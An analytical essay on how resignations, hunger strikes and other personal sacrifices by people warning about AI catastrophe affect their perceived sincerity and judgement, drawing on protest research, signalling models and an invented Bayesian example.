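# When extreme personal sacrifice makes AI risk warners look like zealots

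## How personal sacrifice bears on a warning's credibility

Over the past few years, a growing number of people have warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. They include scientists who helped invent the technology, people who run or work for the companies that sell it, and campaigners with no technical background. Most lose nothing by giving the warning, but a few have sacrificed money, a career or their health. In September 2025, three men went on hunger strike outside the offices of two leading AI developers, Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London (The SF Standard, *Hunger strikers in SF and London*). A sacrifice like that can convince onlookers that the warner is sincere, but also that the warner has lost all sense of proportion, in which case the warning may be taken less seriously than if nobody had suffered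 for it. The question is at what point the second effect outweighs the first.

### Why listeners judge the messenger

The warning itself is no longer fringe. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that AI development might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing it. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Amodei had also signed an earlier statement, quoted in The SF Standard, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has warned of extinction too.

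An ordinary listener has almost no way of checking any of this, partly because of secrecy. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies complained in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that the companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how large the risks are. They wrote that the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with civil society, while confidentiality agreements kept staff from speaking.

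Opening the files would not settle the matter for most people anyway, because specialists disagree about the danger. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) used a survey to study that disagreement. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of disaster. To test whether experts react differently to different arguments, the survey randomly assigned each participant one of four texts, including a piece by the AI textbook author Stuart Russell and a magazine article that did not mention existential risk.

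Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how laypeople should evaluate expert testimony and decide which of two or more rival experts to believe. Short of becoming an expert, a listener can consider the speaker's credentials, how many other experts agree, the speaker's past predictions, and what the speaker stands to gain. Most of these are little help in judging warnings of AI catastrophe, because people with excellent credentials disagree and nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. That leaves the speaker's interests, and many of those who know most hold jobs and shares in the companies they warn about. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reported that sceptics have seen the companies' own talk of danger as a way to make their products seem all-powerful. Someone who gives up the job or the shares is much harder to accuse of that motive.

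AI researchers may have more to gain from proving their good faith than from another qualification, because the public rates them lower for trustworthiness than for competence. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir et al., 2025) reports a survey in which a national panel of US adults rated scientists on five-point scales. In February 2025, AI scientists scored 3.65 for competence, against 3.91 for scientists in general, and 2.97 for trustworthiness, against 3.56. The question covered everyone in the field, builders and warners alike, so the figures are only a rough guide to how a warner would fare. A campaigner with no standing in the field also lacks expertise, which proof of good faith will not supply.

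People who worry about AI are no readier to trust those who speak about it. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults, asked whom people trust for guidance on AI safety. University researchers and international bodies were trusted most. One respondent in five trusted nobody, and among those very concerned about AI's long-term impact the figure was 30 per cent.

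### Sincerity and judgement

From here on, credibility means how much observers let the warner's word change their beliefs. It requires both *sincerity*, meaning that observers think the warner believes the warning, and *judgement*, meaning that they think the warner weighs evidence soundly and would change their mind if the evidence changed.

The textbook chapter *Credibility* traces to Aristotle the idea that a speaker's knowledge and motives are independent. In *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, the psychologists Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) varied the two separately. They asked people to estimate the value of used cars based on the word of sources who differed in mechanical expertise and in bias. Some sources were friends of the buyer and others were friends of the seller.

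The most important case for AI warnings is the speaker who is honest but biased. Audiences do seem to notice such bias. Courthouse News reported research led by Laura Wallace, a psychologist at Ohio State University, which found that news sources people consider honest can still lose credibility if people think they are biased. Openness to correction is also part of credibility. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) measured how trustworthy people find scientists. *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries*, which documents the data, lists separate scales for scientists' honesty, expertise and openness to feedback. Grouping expertise, freedom from bias and openness to correction under "judgement" is therefore a simplification, and a large sacrifice probably puts perceived freedom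 from bias and openness to correction at more risk than perceived expertise.

Suppose a man tells his neighbours that the tap water in their street is unsafe. If he goes on drinking it, they needn't take him seriously. If he spends a few hundred pounds a year on bottled water, he evidently believes what he says, and a sensible neighbour might wonder what he knows. Now suppose he sells his house at a heavy loss to get away. The sale adds little evidence of his sincerity, which was already clear, and it is no substitute for a laboratory test of the water. It might count slightly in favour of his judgement, since a man about to lose that much money has good reason to check first. But if the neighbours learn that he sold without waiting for the test, or after it came back clean, the same loss becomes a reason to discount him, because it suggests that he may have left whatever the result.

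A 2011 field experiment suggests how sincerely people can believe a warning that lacks good evidence. Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster in California, had predicted that Judgement Day would fall on 21 May that year. In the weeks beforehand, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012), in *The Economics of Faith*, offered his followers a choice between $5 immediately and various sums, up to $500, four weeks later, when the prophecy implied money would be worthless. Only one of 23 followers would have accepted less than $500. Among 29 members of a Seventh-day Adventist church, who also expect a Judgement Day but set no date for it, the median sum was $7. The economists calculated from the gap between the groups that the typical follower put the chance of the prophecy coming true at 98.6 per cent or higher. The followers chose in private, so they had no audience to impress. Their answers also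 didn't differ detectably between those whose choice had a 6 per cent chance of counting for real money and those whose choice had a 50 per cent chance.

Camping's followers could hardly have been more sincere, but the world did not end when he said it would. He based his date on numerology and biblical exegesis, so the case is not comparable to the arguments about AI, which specialists on both sides take seriously. It supports the narrower point that what people will give up is a good measure of how strongly they believe, and that they can be almost certain of something false. Augenblick and colleagues also noted that some observers think beliefs so definite and so unwarranted must reflect an unsound mind. After meeting the followers, the economists' own impression was of "overall normalcy".

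From here on, a *zealot* is someone whose commitment, in observers' eyes, does not depend on evidence. A zealot need not be mad or even mistaken. A warner who has read everything and would gladly recant may still get the label, because observers see the sacrifice and seldom see the reasoning that led to it. Observers doubt that a fraud believes the warning, but they are sure that a zealot does and doubt only whether the belief is any guide to the facts. A further sacrifice cannot remove that doubt, because it is only more evidence of sincerity, which nobody disputes. This is a problem for the simple form of signalling theory, in which a greater sacrifice makes a message more convincing.

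### A scale of sacrifice

Warners' sacrifices, roughly in order of severity, are lost pay or shares, a lost career, arrest, a short fast, an open-ended fast and death. A protest fast, or hunger strike, usually lasts until someone meets the protester's demand or a set time has passed.

| Sacrifice | Can the warner undo it? | Bodily harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost pay or shares | Often, by earning again | None | The household's finances |
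| Lost career | In part | None | The household's finances |
| Arrest | In part; a criminal record can last | Usually none | Depends on the act: a blocked road, for instance |
| Short fast | Nearly always | Weakness, some risk of fainting | Worry to family and friends |
| Open-ended fast | Up to a point | Grave, possibly fatal | Distress to family and friends |
| Death | No | Complete | Bereavement |

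The order is a convenience and doesn't measure a single quantity. The lowest place in it goes to the sacrifice of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI with growing concerns about its conduct. He risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by declining to sign an agreement not to disparage the company, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. Plenty of people would rather fast for three days than risk that much money. Yet many observers will see a three-day fast as more extreme, so they are evidently responding to more than the size of the sacrifice.

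Whether a sacrifice can be reversed bears most closely on how observers see the warner's judgement. A researcher who resigns can take another job if the danger recedes, so resigning is compatible with being willing to reconsider. Someone who fasts to the death gives up the chance to reconsider, and observers may infer that they had stopped being willing to well before. Bodily harm also raises the worry that the warner is ill or in despair, which turns listeners' attention from AI to the warner's state of mind. A fast of fixed length involves a known sacrifice, whereas the sacrifice in an open-ended fast depends on somebody else's decision, so an open-ended fast is a demand as well as a statement of belief.

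A protester's personal sacrifice should be distinguished from the harm he does to others. Someone who blocks a road and pays a small fine has given up little but has held up many drivers for an afternoon. If the public turns against him, the size of his sacrifice is unlikely to be the reason. A hunger striker who sits quietly beside an office door gives up far more and disrupts almost no one. People call both acts extreme, but applying findings about road blockades to hunger strikes requires an argument.

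### Attention, sympathy, belief and policy

People who say a protest worked may mean that it drew attention, won sympathy for the protester, led others to believe the warning, or raised support for a policy such as a pause in AI development. People often confuse these effects, but a protest can achieve one without the others.

A recent example is Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, who announced on X in September 2026 that he was resigning and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Huamani reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, but that figure is evidence only of attention. Coxon also said that his fears were not a "marketing stunt", so he presumably expected some readers to doubt his sincerity even though he was giving up his job. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development.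 But Sanders had already called for AI safeguards and regulation, so his support is weak evidence that Coxon changed anyone's mind.

Sympathy for a warner is easy to mistake for belief in the warning, especially when the warner is visibly suffering. A passer-by who brings a hunger striker a blanket and begs him to go home may be concerned for him without believing his forecast.

Many US adults evidently want AI regulated without expecting the worst from it. In the survey by Bryson Gillette, half of US adults thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. Nearly three-quarters wanted slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds backed an immediate pause until safety is proven. The Future of Life Institute, which published the results, has campaigned for a pause, but a university survey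 found a similar pattern. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) questioned 1,330 US adults in February and March 2026 and found that 65 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, though only 42 per cent expected AI's effects on the country over the next decade to be negative. A protest could therefore raise support for a pause without persuading anyone that AI may kill everyone.

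Conversely, belief can shift a good deal when agreement on policy has almost no room to rise. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports identical surveys that 89 people completed before and after a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent, while the share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose only from 93 to 96 per cent. Most of the change in estimates came from newcomers. Of those with little prior familiarity, 60 per cent raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the self-described experts raised theirs and a fifth lowered them. The audience was self-selected and already far more worried than the general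 public. The result is still a useful benchmark for any claim about sacrifice, because the event consisted of argument and involved no hunger strike or similar personal sacrifice.

From here on, "gaining credibility" means that observers believe the warning more because this person gave it. The third outcome, belief in the warning, can also come about in other ways. Guido Reichstadter, one of the 2025 hunger strikers, cited Hinton in support of his case, as The SF Standard noted. A passer-by might have looked up Hinton's reasons and found them convincing. Reichstadter would have helped to persuade that passer-by, but the credibility would be Hinton's. Even a striker whom everybody takes for a zealot can do some good this way, provided that his reputation does not harm that of the people he cites.

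## Why more sacrifice can persuade less

Sociologists have rarely tried to explain how protesters help a cause by making themselves suffer. Biggs (2014), in *When Costs are Benefits*, looked for an explanation in Indian resistance to British rule in the 1920s and 1930s and the American civil rights campaigns of the 1960s. He calls the tactic communicative suffering, meaning an act that harms only the protester and in which the harm is part of the message. Workers in an ordinary strike lose their wages, but they would happily let a rich sympathiser make up the money, because the lost production hurts the employer. A hunger strike, by contrast, depends on the striker actually going without food.

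### What suffering can convey

Suffering can carry two messages, in Biggs's account. One is *unequal harm*, in which a stronger party hurts a weaker one who neither strikes back nor threatens to. The other is *voluntary sacrifice*, in which someone deliberately chooses an act that will harm them and benefit a collective cause. Gandhi and eighty followers made a voluntary sacrifice when they walked more than 200 miles to the sea in 1930 to defy the salt tax, and nobody attacked them. At Amritsar in 1919, General Dyer's troops fired without warning on a rally and killed at least 400 people, who suffered unequal harm they had not sought. Both messages were present at the Dharasana salt works in 1930, where marchers walked up to police who clubbed them down with steel-tipped sticks, and no marcher raised an arm in defence.

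What follows depends on who is watching. Constituents already side with the movement and might join it. Publics have no direct part in the conflict. Authorities believe in the system that the protesters are attacking. Biggs lists seven mechanisms by which suffering can affect them:

| Audience | On seeing unequal harm | On seeing voluntary sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Constituents | Empathy with the victims, anger at those who hurt them | Gratitude, and so an obligation to contribute; separately, assurance that the protesters are committed |
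| Publics | The system comes to look illegitimate | The protesters look courageous, and so worthy of what they ask |
| Authorities | Shame | Recognition that they cannot deter the protesters |

He thinks four of the seven matter most in practice: all three effects on constituents, and the public's loss of faith in the system.

### What a fast outside an office lacks

A hunger striker outside an AI company makes a voluntary sacrifice, but the company has not physically harmed him. The effects in the table that depend on unequal harm therefore do not apply, including the only effect on the general public that Biggs considers important. Respect for courage could still apply, but Biggs expects it to matter where rulers justify themselves by calling the people they rule inferior, as defenders of the British Empire and of segregation did. AI development does not fit that description, because nobody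 defends it by calling its critics cowards.

The striker could reply that the companies are doing unequal harm by endangering billions of people who never agreed to the risk. But that is the claim in dispute, and his hunger is no evidence of what machines will do. The civil rights protesters were in a better position because their sacrifices were evidence about their own lives. When a student went to jail for trying to buy lunch, her willingness to do so showed how badly segregation affected her.

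A company can also avoid unequal harm by leaving the striker alone. In Albany, Georgia, the police chief Laurie Pritchett had civil rights marchers arrested without violence, and Martin Luther King later said that the movement there gradually died with none of its demands met. A firm that tells its guards to be polite is following the same policy.

Sacrifice works better on people who already agree. During a lockout of textile workers in Ahmedabad in 1918, Gandhi urged the workers to hold out for more pay. One of his staff reported the workers' complaint that he and another leader came and went by car and ate elegant food while they starved. The next day he gave up both food and the car, and two days later the two sides reached a compromise. Biggs uses signalling theory to explain the effect on the workers. An opportunist takes part only while he stands to gain more than he loses, so anyone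 who gives up more than he could hope to gain isn't an opportunist. The workers already believed they deserved higher wages. They doubted only whether Gandhi was sincere, and his fast removed that doubt. By contrast, most people who hear a warning about AI doubt the danger itself.

Observers may not see a sacrifice at all. Biggs stresses that unequal harm and voluntary sacrifice are interpretations, which depend partly on what observers already believe. They can accuse a hunger striker of eating in secret. Even when someone has indisputably died for a cause, as in a self-immolation, they can deny that the death was a choice by calling the protester deranged or the dupe of an organisation. Observers who see a zealot accept that he chose to suffer, but they too learn nothing about the cause from his suffering. People are more likely to recognise a voluntary sacrifice when they identify with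 the protester or think the cause legitimate, so the listeners a warner most needs to win over are the least likely to recognise one.

Protesters can make this worse by how they explain themselves. Biggs notes that they often hide the calculation behind their suffering for fear of being accused of manipulation. But calculation is also a sign of judgement, so hiding it works against an AI warner. A hunger striker who says he chose a fast as the most effective tactic risks being accused of staging a stunt. If he says instead that his conscience left him no choice, he sounds sincere, but also like someone no argument could have stopped.

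### People who would have acted anyway

In *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (1993), the political scientist Susanne Lohmann explains mathematically why observers should ignore some protest, even when it requires sacrifice. In the model, a leader must decide whether to change a policy, and each citizen has some private information about it. Some extremists act whatever their information is, because they want to push the leader's decision their way. Others stay home and hope that she decides in ignorance. Moderates who barely care which policy wins also stay home. Only the remaining citizens, the activist moderates, convey information by acting. The leader therefore subtracts the number of extremists she expected, and changes the policy only if she estimates that enough activist moderates turned out. If 1,000 people march and she thinks 900 would have marched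 regardless, she learns only from the other 100.

Lohmann's *Information Aggregation through Costly Political Action* (1994) presents a companion model in which voters make the decision instead of the leader. Political action that requires personal sacrifice can save voters from mistakes if it happens before the vote, but it can also add noise, and in some cases they would do better without it.

Lohmann's extremist acts the same way whatever he knows, so observers find it hard to tell him from a zealot, even if he is rational and well informed. Large crowds avoid this problem. In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, Lohmann (1994) applied the theory to 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991, which she interprets as having made public what many East Germans privately knew about their regime. Turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November 1989, days before the Berlin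 Wall fell. Nobody could attribute a crowd of that size to a few fanatics, whereas one man on a folding chair outside an office is easy to dismiss as a fanatic.

Her approach also suggests a limit to what a sober person will pay. A small example in Lohmann (1997), in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, has ten people, of whom at least three must join a revolt for it to succeed. Success is worth 1 to each of them, and each has a private cost of joining somewhere between 0 and 1. A person's own decision matters only if exactly two of the other nine join. So each person joins if the cost is below a cut-off *c*, at which the cost equals the chance of being decisive:

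36 × *c*² × (1 − *c*)⁷ = *c*

The equation has three solutions, at 0, about 0.04 and about 0.28. Even in the most active case, nobody gives up more than 28 per cent of what success is worth to them. Anyone seen giving up more must either be reasoning differently or value success far more highly.

A person who thinks that AI will probably kill their children could rationally make a huge sacrifice for a small chance of preventing it. An observer who thinks the danger is remote will set a much lower limit on how much sacrifice is reasonable, and will think the person has gone far past it.

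The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp criticised Lohmann's formal approach for its unrealistic assumptions and lack of empirical evidence. He argued that surveys from 1990 show that East German protesters overestimated their chance of changing the regime. Lohmann had already objected that the people surveyed knew by then that they had won, which could have distorted their memories. If Opp is right, ordinary people will sometimes sacrifice more than a careful calculation would justify, so a large sacrifice is weaker evidence of zealotry than Lohmann's example implies.

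### What observers infer about motive

Lohmann's leader estimates the make-up of a crowd, but observers of a single warner have to infer that person's motives from the act. In the early 1970s the social psychologist Harold Kelley proposed that when someone does something despite the sacrifice or risk involved, observers infer a stronger motive. He called this the augmentation principle. A researcher who gives up a well-paid job to warn about AI evidently feels strongly.

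Under the augmentation principle, a sacrifice makes the motive behind it look stronger but doesn't show what that motive is. The person may be responding to alarming evidence, or may be driven by devotion to a group, a craving for attention or despair. A greater sacrifice strengthens whichever explanation the observer already had in mind. *Augmentation, Single Causation, Discounting, and Minimum Causation in Attributions*, an experiment published in *Basic and Applied Social Psychology*, found that people were significantly more certain of a cause under augmentation than when a single cause was present, although earlier tests of Kelley's ideas had given inconsistent results. A listener who already suspected fanaticism may therefore be surer of it after a hunger strike.

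Observers also seem uneasy about people who campaign without an obvious personal stake. *The norm of self-interest* (Miller, 2001) argues that Western cultures have a norm that self-interest both does and should drive behaviour, so people act and talk as though they care more about their material interests than they do. In experiments Rebecca Ratner and Dale Miller published the same year, participants expected others to judge them badly if they took action for a cause in which they had no stake. Other participants reported surprise and anger at a person who did so. The reaction was similar when someone had a stake but took the side that went against it, as an AI employee with shares would by calling for a slowdown.

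So if a warner gives up his shares, nobody can say he is promoting the product for profit, but some people may wonder what he is getting out of the warning instead. These experiments concerned ordinary activism, and being angry with someone is not the same as disbelieving them, so they don't show that selfless warners lose credibility. The last experiment does suggest a remedy. People without a stake became as willing to act as people with one once the researchers had given them some standing in the matter. A warner who explains that he expects to die in the catastrophe with everyone else is claiming that kind of standing, though this will do little to persuade listeners who expect no catastrophe.

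### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose observers hear someone warn about AI and think he could be a sober expert, a zealot or an opportunist. The sober expert believes the warning because of good evidence and would drop it if the evidence changed, while the opportunist doesn't believe it and wants money or attention. Before the warner makes any sacrifice, observers give a probability of 0.4 to the sober expert, 0.1 to the zealot and 0.5 to the opportunist.

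Now he resigns from his job, which is a real sacrifice. Observers think the chance of doing this is 0.5 for a sober expert, 0.8 for a zealot and 0.05 for an opportunist. Using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, they multiply each starting probability by the matching chance and get 0.2, 0.08 and 0.025. These add up to 0.305, so the probability that he is a sober expert is 0.2 divided by 0.305, or about 0.66.

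Suppose instead that he starves himself. Observers think this is unlikely for anyone, with a probability of 0.01 for a sober expert, 0.2 for a zealot and 0.001 for an opportunist. Multiplying by the prior probabilities as before gives 0.004, 0.02 and 0.0005, so the probability that he is a sober expert falls to about 0.16.

| What the warner does | Sober expert | Zealot | Opportunist | Sincere (expert or zealot) |
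|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only warns | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Resigns at a cost | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Starves | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Starves, where observers put the sober expert's chance at 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The probability that he is sincere rises with each sacrifice, from 0.5 to 0.92 to 0.98, but the probability that he is sober rises and then falls. Resigning helps him only because it nearly rules out that he is an opportunist. Even then, the odds that he is a sober expert rather than a zealot fall from 4:1 to 5:2. Starving makes opportunism slightly less likely still, but the odds become 5:1 that he is a zealot rather than a sober expert.

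These figures affect how strongly a listener believes the warning. Suppose that sober experts give the warning only when the danger is real, that the other two give it whether or not it is, and that the listener would otherwise put the chance of danger at 10 per cent. The warning alone raises her estimate to 46 per cent. Her estimate rises to 69 per cent if the warner also resigns, but only to 25 per cent if he starves himself. Starving himself therefore leaves her more worried than she was before, but much less worried than if he had only given the warning.

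The last row of the table changes only how likely observers think a sober expert is to fast, from 0.01 to 0.1. With that change, the fast raises the probability that the warner is a sober expert as much as the resignation did. The break-even value, at which fasting leaves that probability at 0.4, is about 0.034, or one in 29. The warner, his reasons and his fast are the same in both rows, so the point at which more sacrifice starts to persuade less depends on what observers think sober people do in an emergency.

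Whether observers think a hunger striker is sober depends on whether they think there is an emergency. Most people would think a man unhinged for jumping from a first-floor window, but sensible if the house were on fire. Observers who already regard AI as an emergency will find it easier to imagine a sober person starving over it, so a hunger strike should most impress people who are already convinced. Custom probably matters too. In north India, as Biggs mentions, a traditional way to seek redress was to sit outside an opponent's home and refuse to leave or eat until satisfied. People who grew up with that tradition have reason to think that sober people sometimes fast, but few people in San Francisco or London grew up with it.

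The warner's earlier reputation also matters. If observers had initially put the probability that he was a zealot at only 0.01, and added the difference to the probability that he was an opportunist, the original fast would have raised the probability that he was a sober expert to about 0.61. A scientist with decades of careful work behind her can therefore keep her credibility after a gesture that would ruin a stranger's.

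### What the example leaves out

The arithmetic applies to people who have heard the warning and are weighing it calmly. Most people haven't heard it, and suffering makes news. According to Biggs, the journalist Webb Miller's report of the beatings at Dharasana appeared in more than 1,300 newspapers. A fast that reaches 100,000 people and moves each from 10 to 25 per cent changes more minds than a quiet warning that reaches 1,000 people and moves each from 10 to 46 per cent.

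Emotion can also change what people do without changing what they believe. John Court Curry, a senior English police officer in Bombay, thought that British rule was legitimate and that the authorities could not let lawbreakers carry on. Yet he felt physically sick whenever the Congress movement staged a large demonstration, though never during serious riots. He blamed his distaste for using force on people who offered none. He resigned in 1930. Curry was reacting to one-sided force, which is absent from a fast outside an office, but an AI company employee who walks past a starving man every morning might feel something similar without changing their forecasts about AI.

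Prior hostility has the opposite effect. In the example, the listener gives a zealot's word no weight, so her estimate can never fall below the 10 per cent she started with. But a person who dislikes the warner may treat his support for an idea as a reason to reject it, and may not even grant that he is sincere. In 1965 a white woman in Selma, Alabama, wrote to the president that black leaders had bombed their own homes and churches and blamed white southerners. To cover an observer like her, the example would need a fourth kind of warner, one who fakes the suffering.

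## Experiments on extreme protest and public support

The listener in the worked example is invented, and real people may not reason as she does. Psychologists and political scientists have tested how the public reacts to extreme protest, but nearly always with protesters who block roads, damage property or threaten people. In most of these experiments, observers withdraw support from the protesters, but the results differ on whether they also turn against the cause. Very little of the research concerns protesters who harm only themselves.

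### The activist's dilemma

According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the social psychologist Matthew Feinberg struggled to sympathise with protesters who blocked his path on the Berkeley campus, even though he supported their cause. The encounter led to the best-known experiments on extreme protest, reported in *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020). The paper defines an *extreme protest action* as one that people perceive as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both. The definition does not include harm to oneself, so a quiet hunger strike would count as extreme only if people found it highly disruptive.

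The six experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to Dolan (2020) in *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support*. The researchers recruited participants across the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The researchers preregistered three of the experiments, putting their plans on record before collecting data.

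Participants were randomly assigned to learn about a moderate or an extreme version of a protest. In the animal rights experiment, activists either marched peacefully outside a testing facility or broke in and released the animals. In the Black Lives Matter experiment, everyone read a news article about a march, but only the extreme version included a chant about frying police ("pigs") like bacon. In another experiment, opponents of Donald Trump blocked a busy street near one of his rallies. The Washington Examiner's article *The Activist's Dilemma* describes these three experiments from an early draft of the paper. The published version also covers anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic.

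In all six experiments, people supported the movement less when its protesters behaved more extremely, and in five they also supported its central cause less. People's prior views made little difference. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reported that conservatives became less supportive of anti-abortion activists who blocked a clinic, and liberals of anti-Trump protesters who blocked a road. Protesters who disrupted other people's lives therefore lost support even among people who already agreed with them, the group that signalling theory predicts will respond best to a sacrifice.

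The Trump experiment even produced a backlash. Support for Trump rose among participants who read about the blocked road, but did not change significantly among those who read about a moderate protest or those in a control group. The effect was modest. The Washington Examiner reports it as F(1, 108) = 5.80, which works out at about 5 per cent of the relevant variation in people's answers. The evidence is also fairly modest. The p-value was 0.018, meaning that if the blockade had no real effect, a difference this large would turn up by chance about twice in a hundred experiments.

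In the last three experiments, Feinberg and colleagues also examined why support fell. Participants rated extreme actions as more immoral. Those who thought the actions immoral felt less emotional connection to the movement. Those who felt less connected identified with it less, and those who identified with it less tended to support it less. The researchers tested the whole chain with serial mediation, a statistical method for checking whether an effect could pass through several steps in a given order. The method cannot establish the order by itself, because the researchers randomly assigned only the type of protest. People who stop identifying with a group might, for instance, start to judge its behaviour more harshly.

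The experiments are good evidence that extreme protest can be unpopular, but only indirect evidence that it makes people look like zealots. No step in the chain concerns the protesters' judgement. A driver stuck behind a blockade may think the people in the road are selfish without thinking they have misread the evidence about the climate. The experiments also measured support, and people can support a movement less while believing its warning as much as before.

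### What activists expect

Activists seem to expect the opposite of what the experiments found. The same researchers surveyed 121 activists, and all but seven were at least "somewhat willing" to take part in extreme protest. Their working paper, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, attributes this willingness to a belief that extreme tactics win popular support. However, according to Faunalytics' *Extreme And Effective Aren't The Same*, a summary for animal advocates, the activists who believed most strongly that extreme tactics would raise awareness did not expect them to win converts.

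*Hunger strike*, an entry in Beautiful Trouble's collection of activist tactics, offers similar encouragement to would-be hunger strikers. It says a well-planned fast can "elevate the cause and credibility" of the people who undertake it. An AI warner might fast because he believes this. If the fast then puts people off, some of them may conclude that he is a poor judge of other things too. That would be unfair, since predicting how strangers will react to a hunger strike is a different skill from assessing the dangers of AI. But observers have few other chances to assess his judgement.

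### Immoral, unreasonable or irrational

An earlier experiment by an overlapping team comes closer to testing how people perceive protesters' judgement. In *Does Violent Protest Backfire?* (2018), Simpson, Willer and Feinberg gave 800 people a scenario based on violent clashes between white nationalists and anti-racist counter-protesters in Charlottesville, Virginia, and Berkeley, California. When the anti-racists used violence, participants saw them as less reasonable, identified with them less and supported them less. Their violence could also increase support for the white nationalists.

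Violence by the white nationalists did not change what people thought of them. In Stanford News (2018), Willer attributed this to people already seeing them as extremely unreasonable. Similarly, a hunger strike may damage a respected researcher's reputation for judgement, but a campaigner whom everyone already considers a zealot has no such reputation to lose.

However, "unreasonable" can describe someone who ignores evidence, or someone who asks too much of others or treats them unfairly. A participant who calls a man unreasonable for hitting an opponent probably isn't commenting on how well he weighs evidence. The experiment shows that violence damages something related to perceived judgement, but participants could give the same answers while thinking the protesters had all their facts right.

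Kutlaca, van Zomeren and Epstude (2020), in *Friends or foes?*, did ask about rationality. In field experiments around student protests in the Netherlands and environmental protests in Paris, participants read about a fictitious activist or non-activist and rated that person on adjectives including "irrational" and "realistic". The researchers varied the person's reasons for joining or staying away, but not how extreme the person's actions were. The two adjectives also did not match well as a measure of rationality. In the first study, where 190 student protesters rated a student who had stayed at home, the correlation between them was only 0.26, with "irrational" reverse-scored.

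The second study is more relevant to warners because it asked 145 non-activists to rate an activist. They viewed him rather positively, especially if he gave collective reasons for protesting. A hunger striker might therefore do better to say that everyone is in danger and shares a duty to act than to cite tactics or conscience. However, the activist in the experiment was attending an ordinary protest, not refusing food.

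Kutlaca and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people who saw activists as militant or eccentric were less likely to adopt the behaviour that activists recommended. A poor opinion of activists therefore seems to be connected with ignoring their advice, although seeing someone as eccentric is not quite the same as seeing them as a zealot. The causation could run in either direction, since people who dislike the advice have a motive for thinking the activists odd.

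None of these experiments varied how extreme a protester was and then asked participants whether he weighed evidence soundly or would change his mind if the evidence changed. A fairly simple experiment could test this directly. Researchers could give everyone the same description of an AI scientist, with the same qualifications and arguments, then tell them at random that she had resigned, had fasted for three days, or would fast until her company stopped building more powerful systems. Participants would rate her sincerity and judgement separately and estimate the danger before and after reading about her. The worked example would have some support if, as her action became more extreme, participants did not merely like her less but rated her sincerity higher and her judgement lower, and changed their estimates less.

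### When the cause escapes the damage

More recent research suggests that a protest can help its cause even if it makes the protesters unpopular. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two experiments by Jarren Nylund, a graduate student at the University of Queensland, and his colleagues. The first was conducted with 178 psychology students in Australia, and the second with 511 British people chosen to match the country's mix of political views. Participants read about climate activists who either held up placards at a peaceful rally or blockaded a property and defaced it with spray paint.

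As in the American experiments, people saw the extreme protesters as more immoral, felt less connected to them, identified with them less and supported their group less. But the researchers found no drop in support for the wider climate movement or for climate action. In the British experiment, people who read about the extreme protest were more concerned about climate change, and more inclined to act on it, than those who read about the peaceful rally.

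People in that experiment thought worse of the messengers and still took the message more seriously. The equivalent for an AI warner would be that people believe the warning more without finding the warner more credible. Nylund suggests that climate change is now so widely recognised as urgent that support for action can survive dislike of the people demanding it. Warnings of AI catastrophe have less public agreement behind them. Fewer than half of US adults in the Annenberg survey expected AI's effects on the country to be negative, let alone catastrophic. On the other hand, concern may have more room to grow on an issue that people have thought about less.

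Nylund and his colleagues also found, contrary to their expectations, that people judged the protest no differently when its target was a fossil fuel company's headquarters than when it was a shopping centre or department store. Nylund thinks participants may have seen both the company's employees and the shoppers as fairly ordinary people. Protesters who blockade an AI company's entrance instead of a public road may therefore get less credit for that choice than they expect.

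The effect of a protest does seem to depend on what people think of the authorities. Thomas and Louis showed 332 Australians invented news articles about violent and non-violent protests, as described in PsyPost's *Study on protesting finds non-violence better communicates the illegitimacy of a situation*. Non-violence was generally more persuasive, because it better conveyed that something was wrong and that people could change it. But where participants knew the authorities to be corrupt, non-violent protest increased their support for more extreme methods. If that carries over to companies, a peaceful fast could make passers-by who already think the company is corrupt more tolerant of harsher tactics, which the faster may not want.

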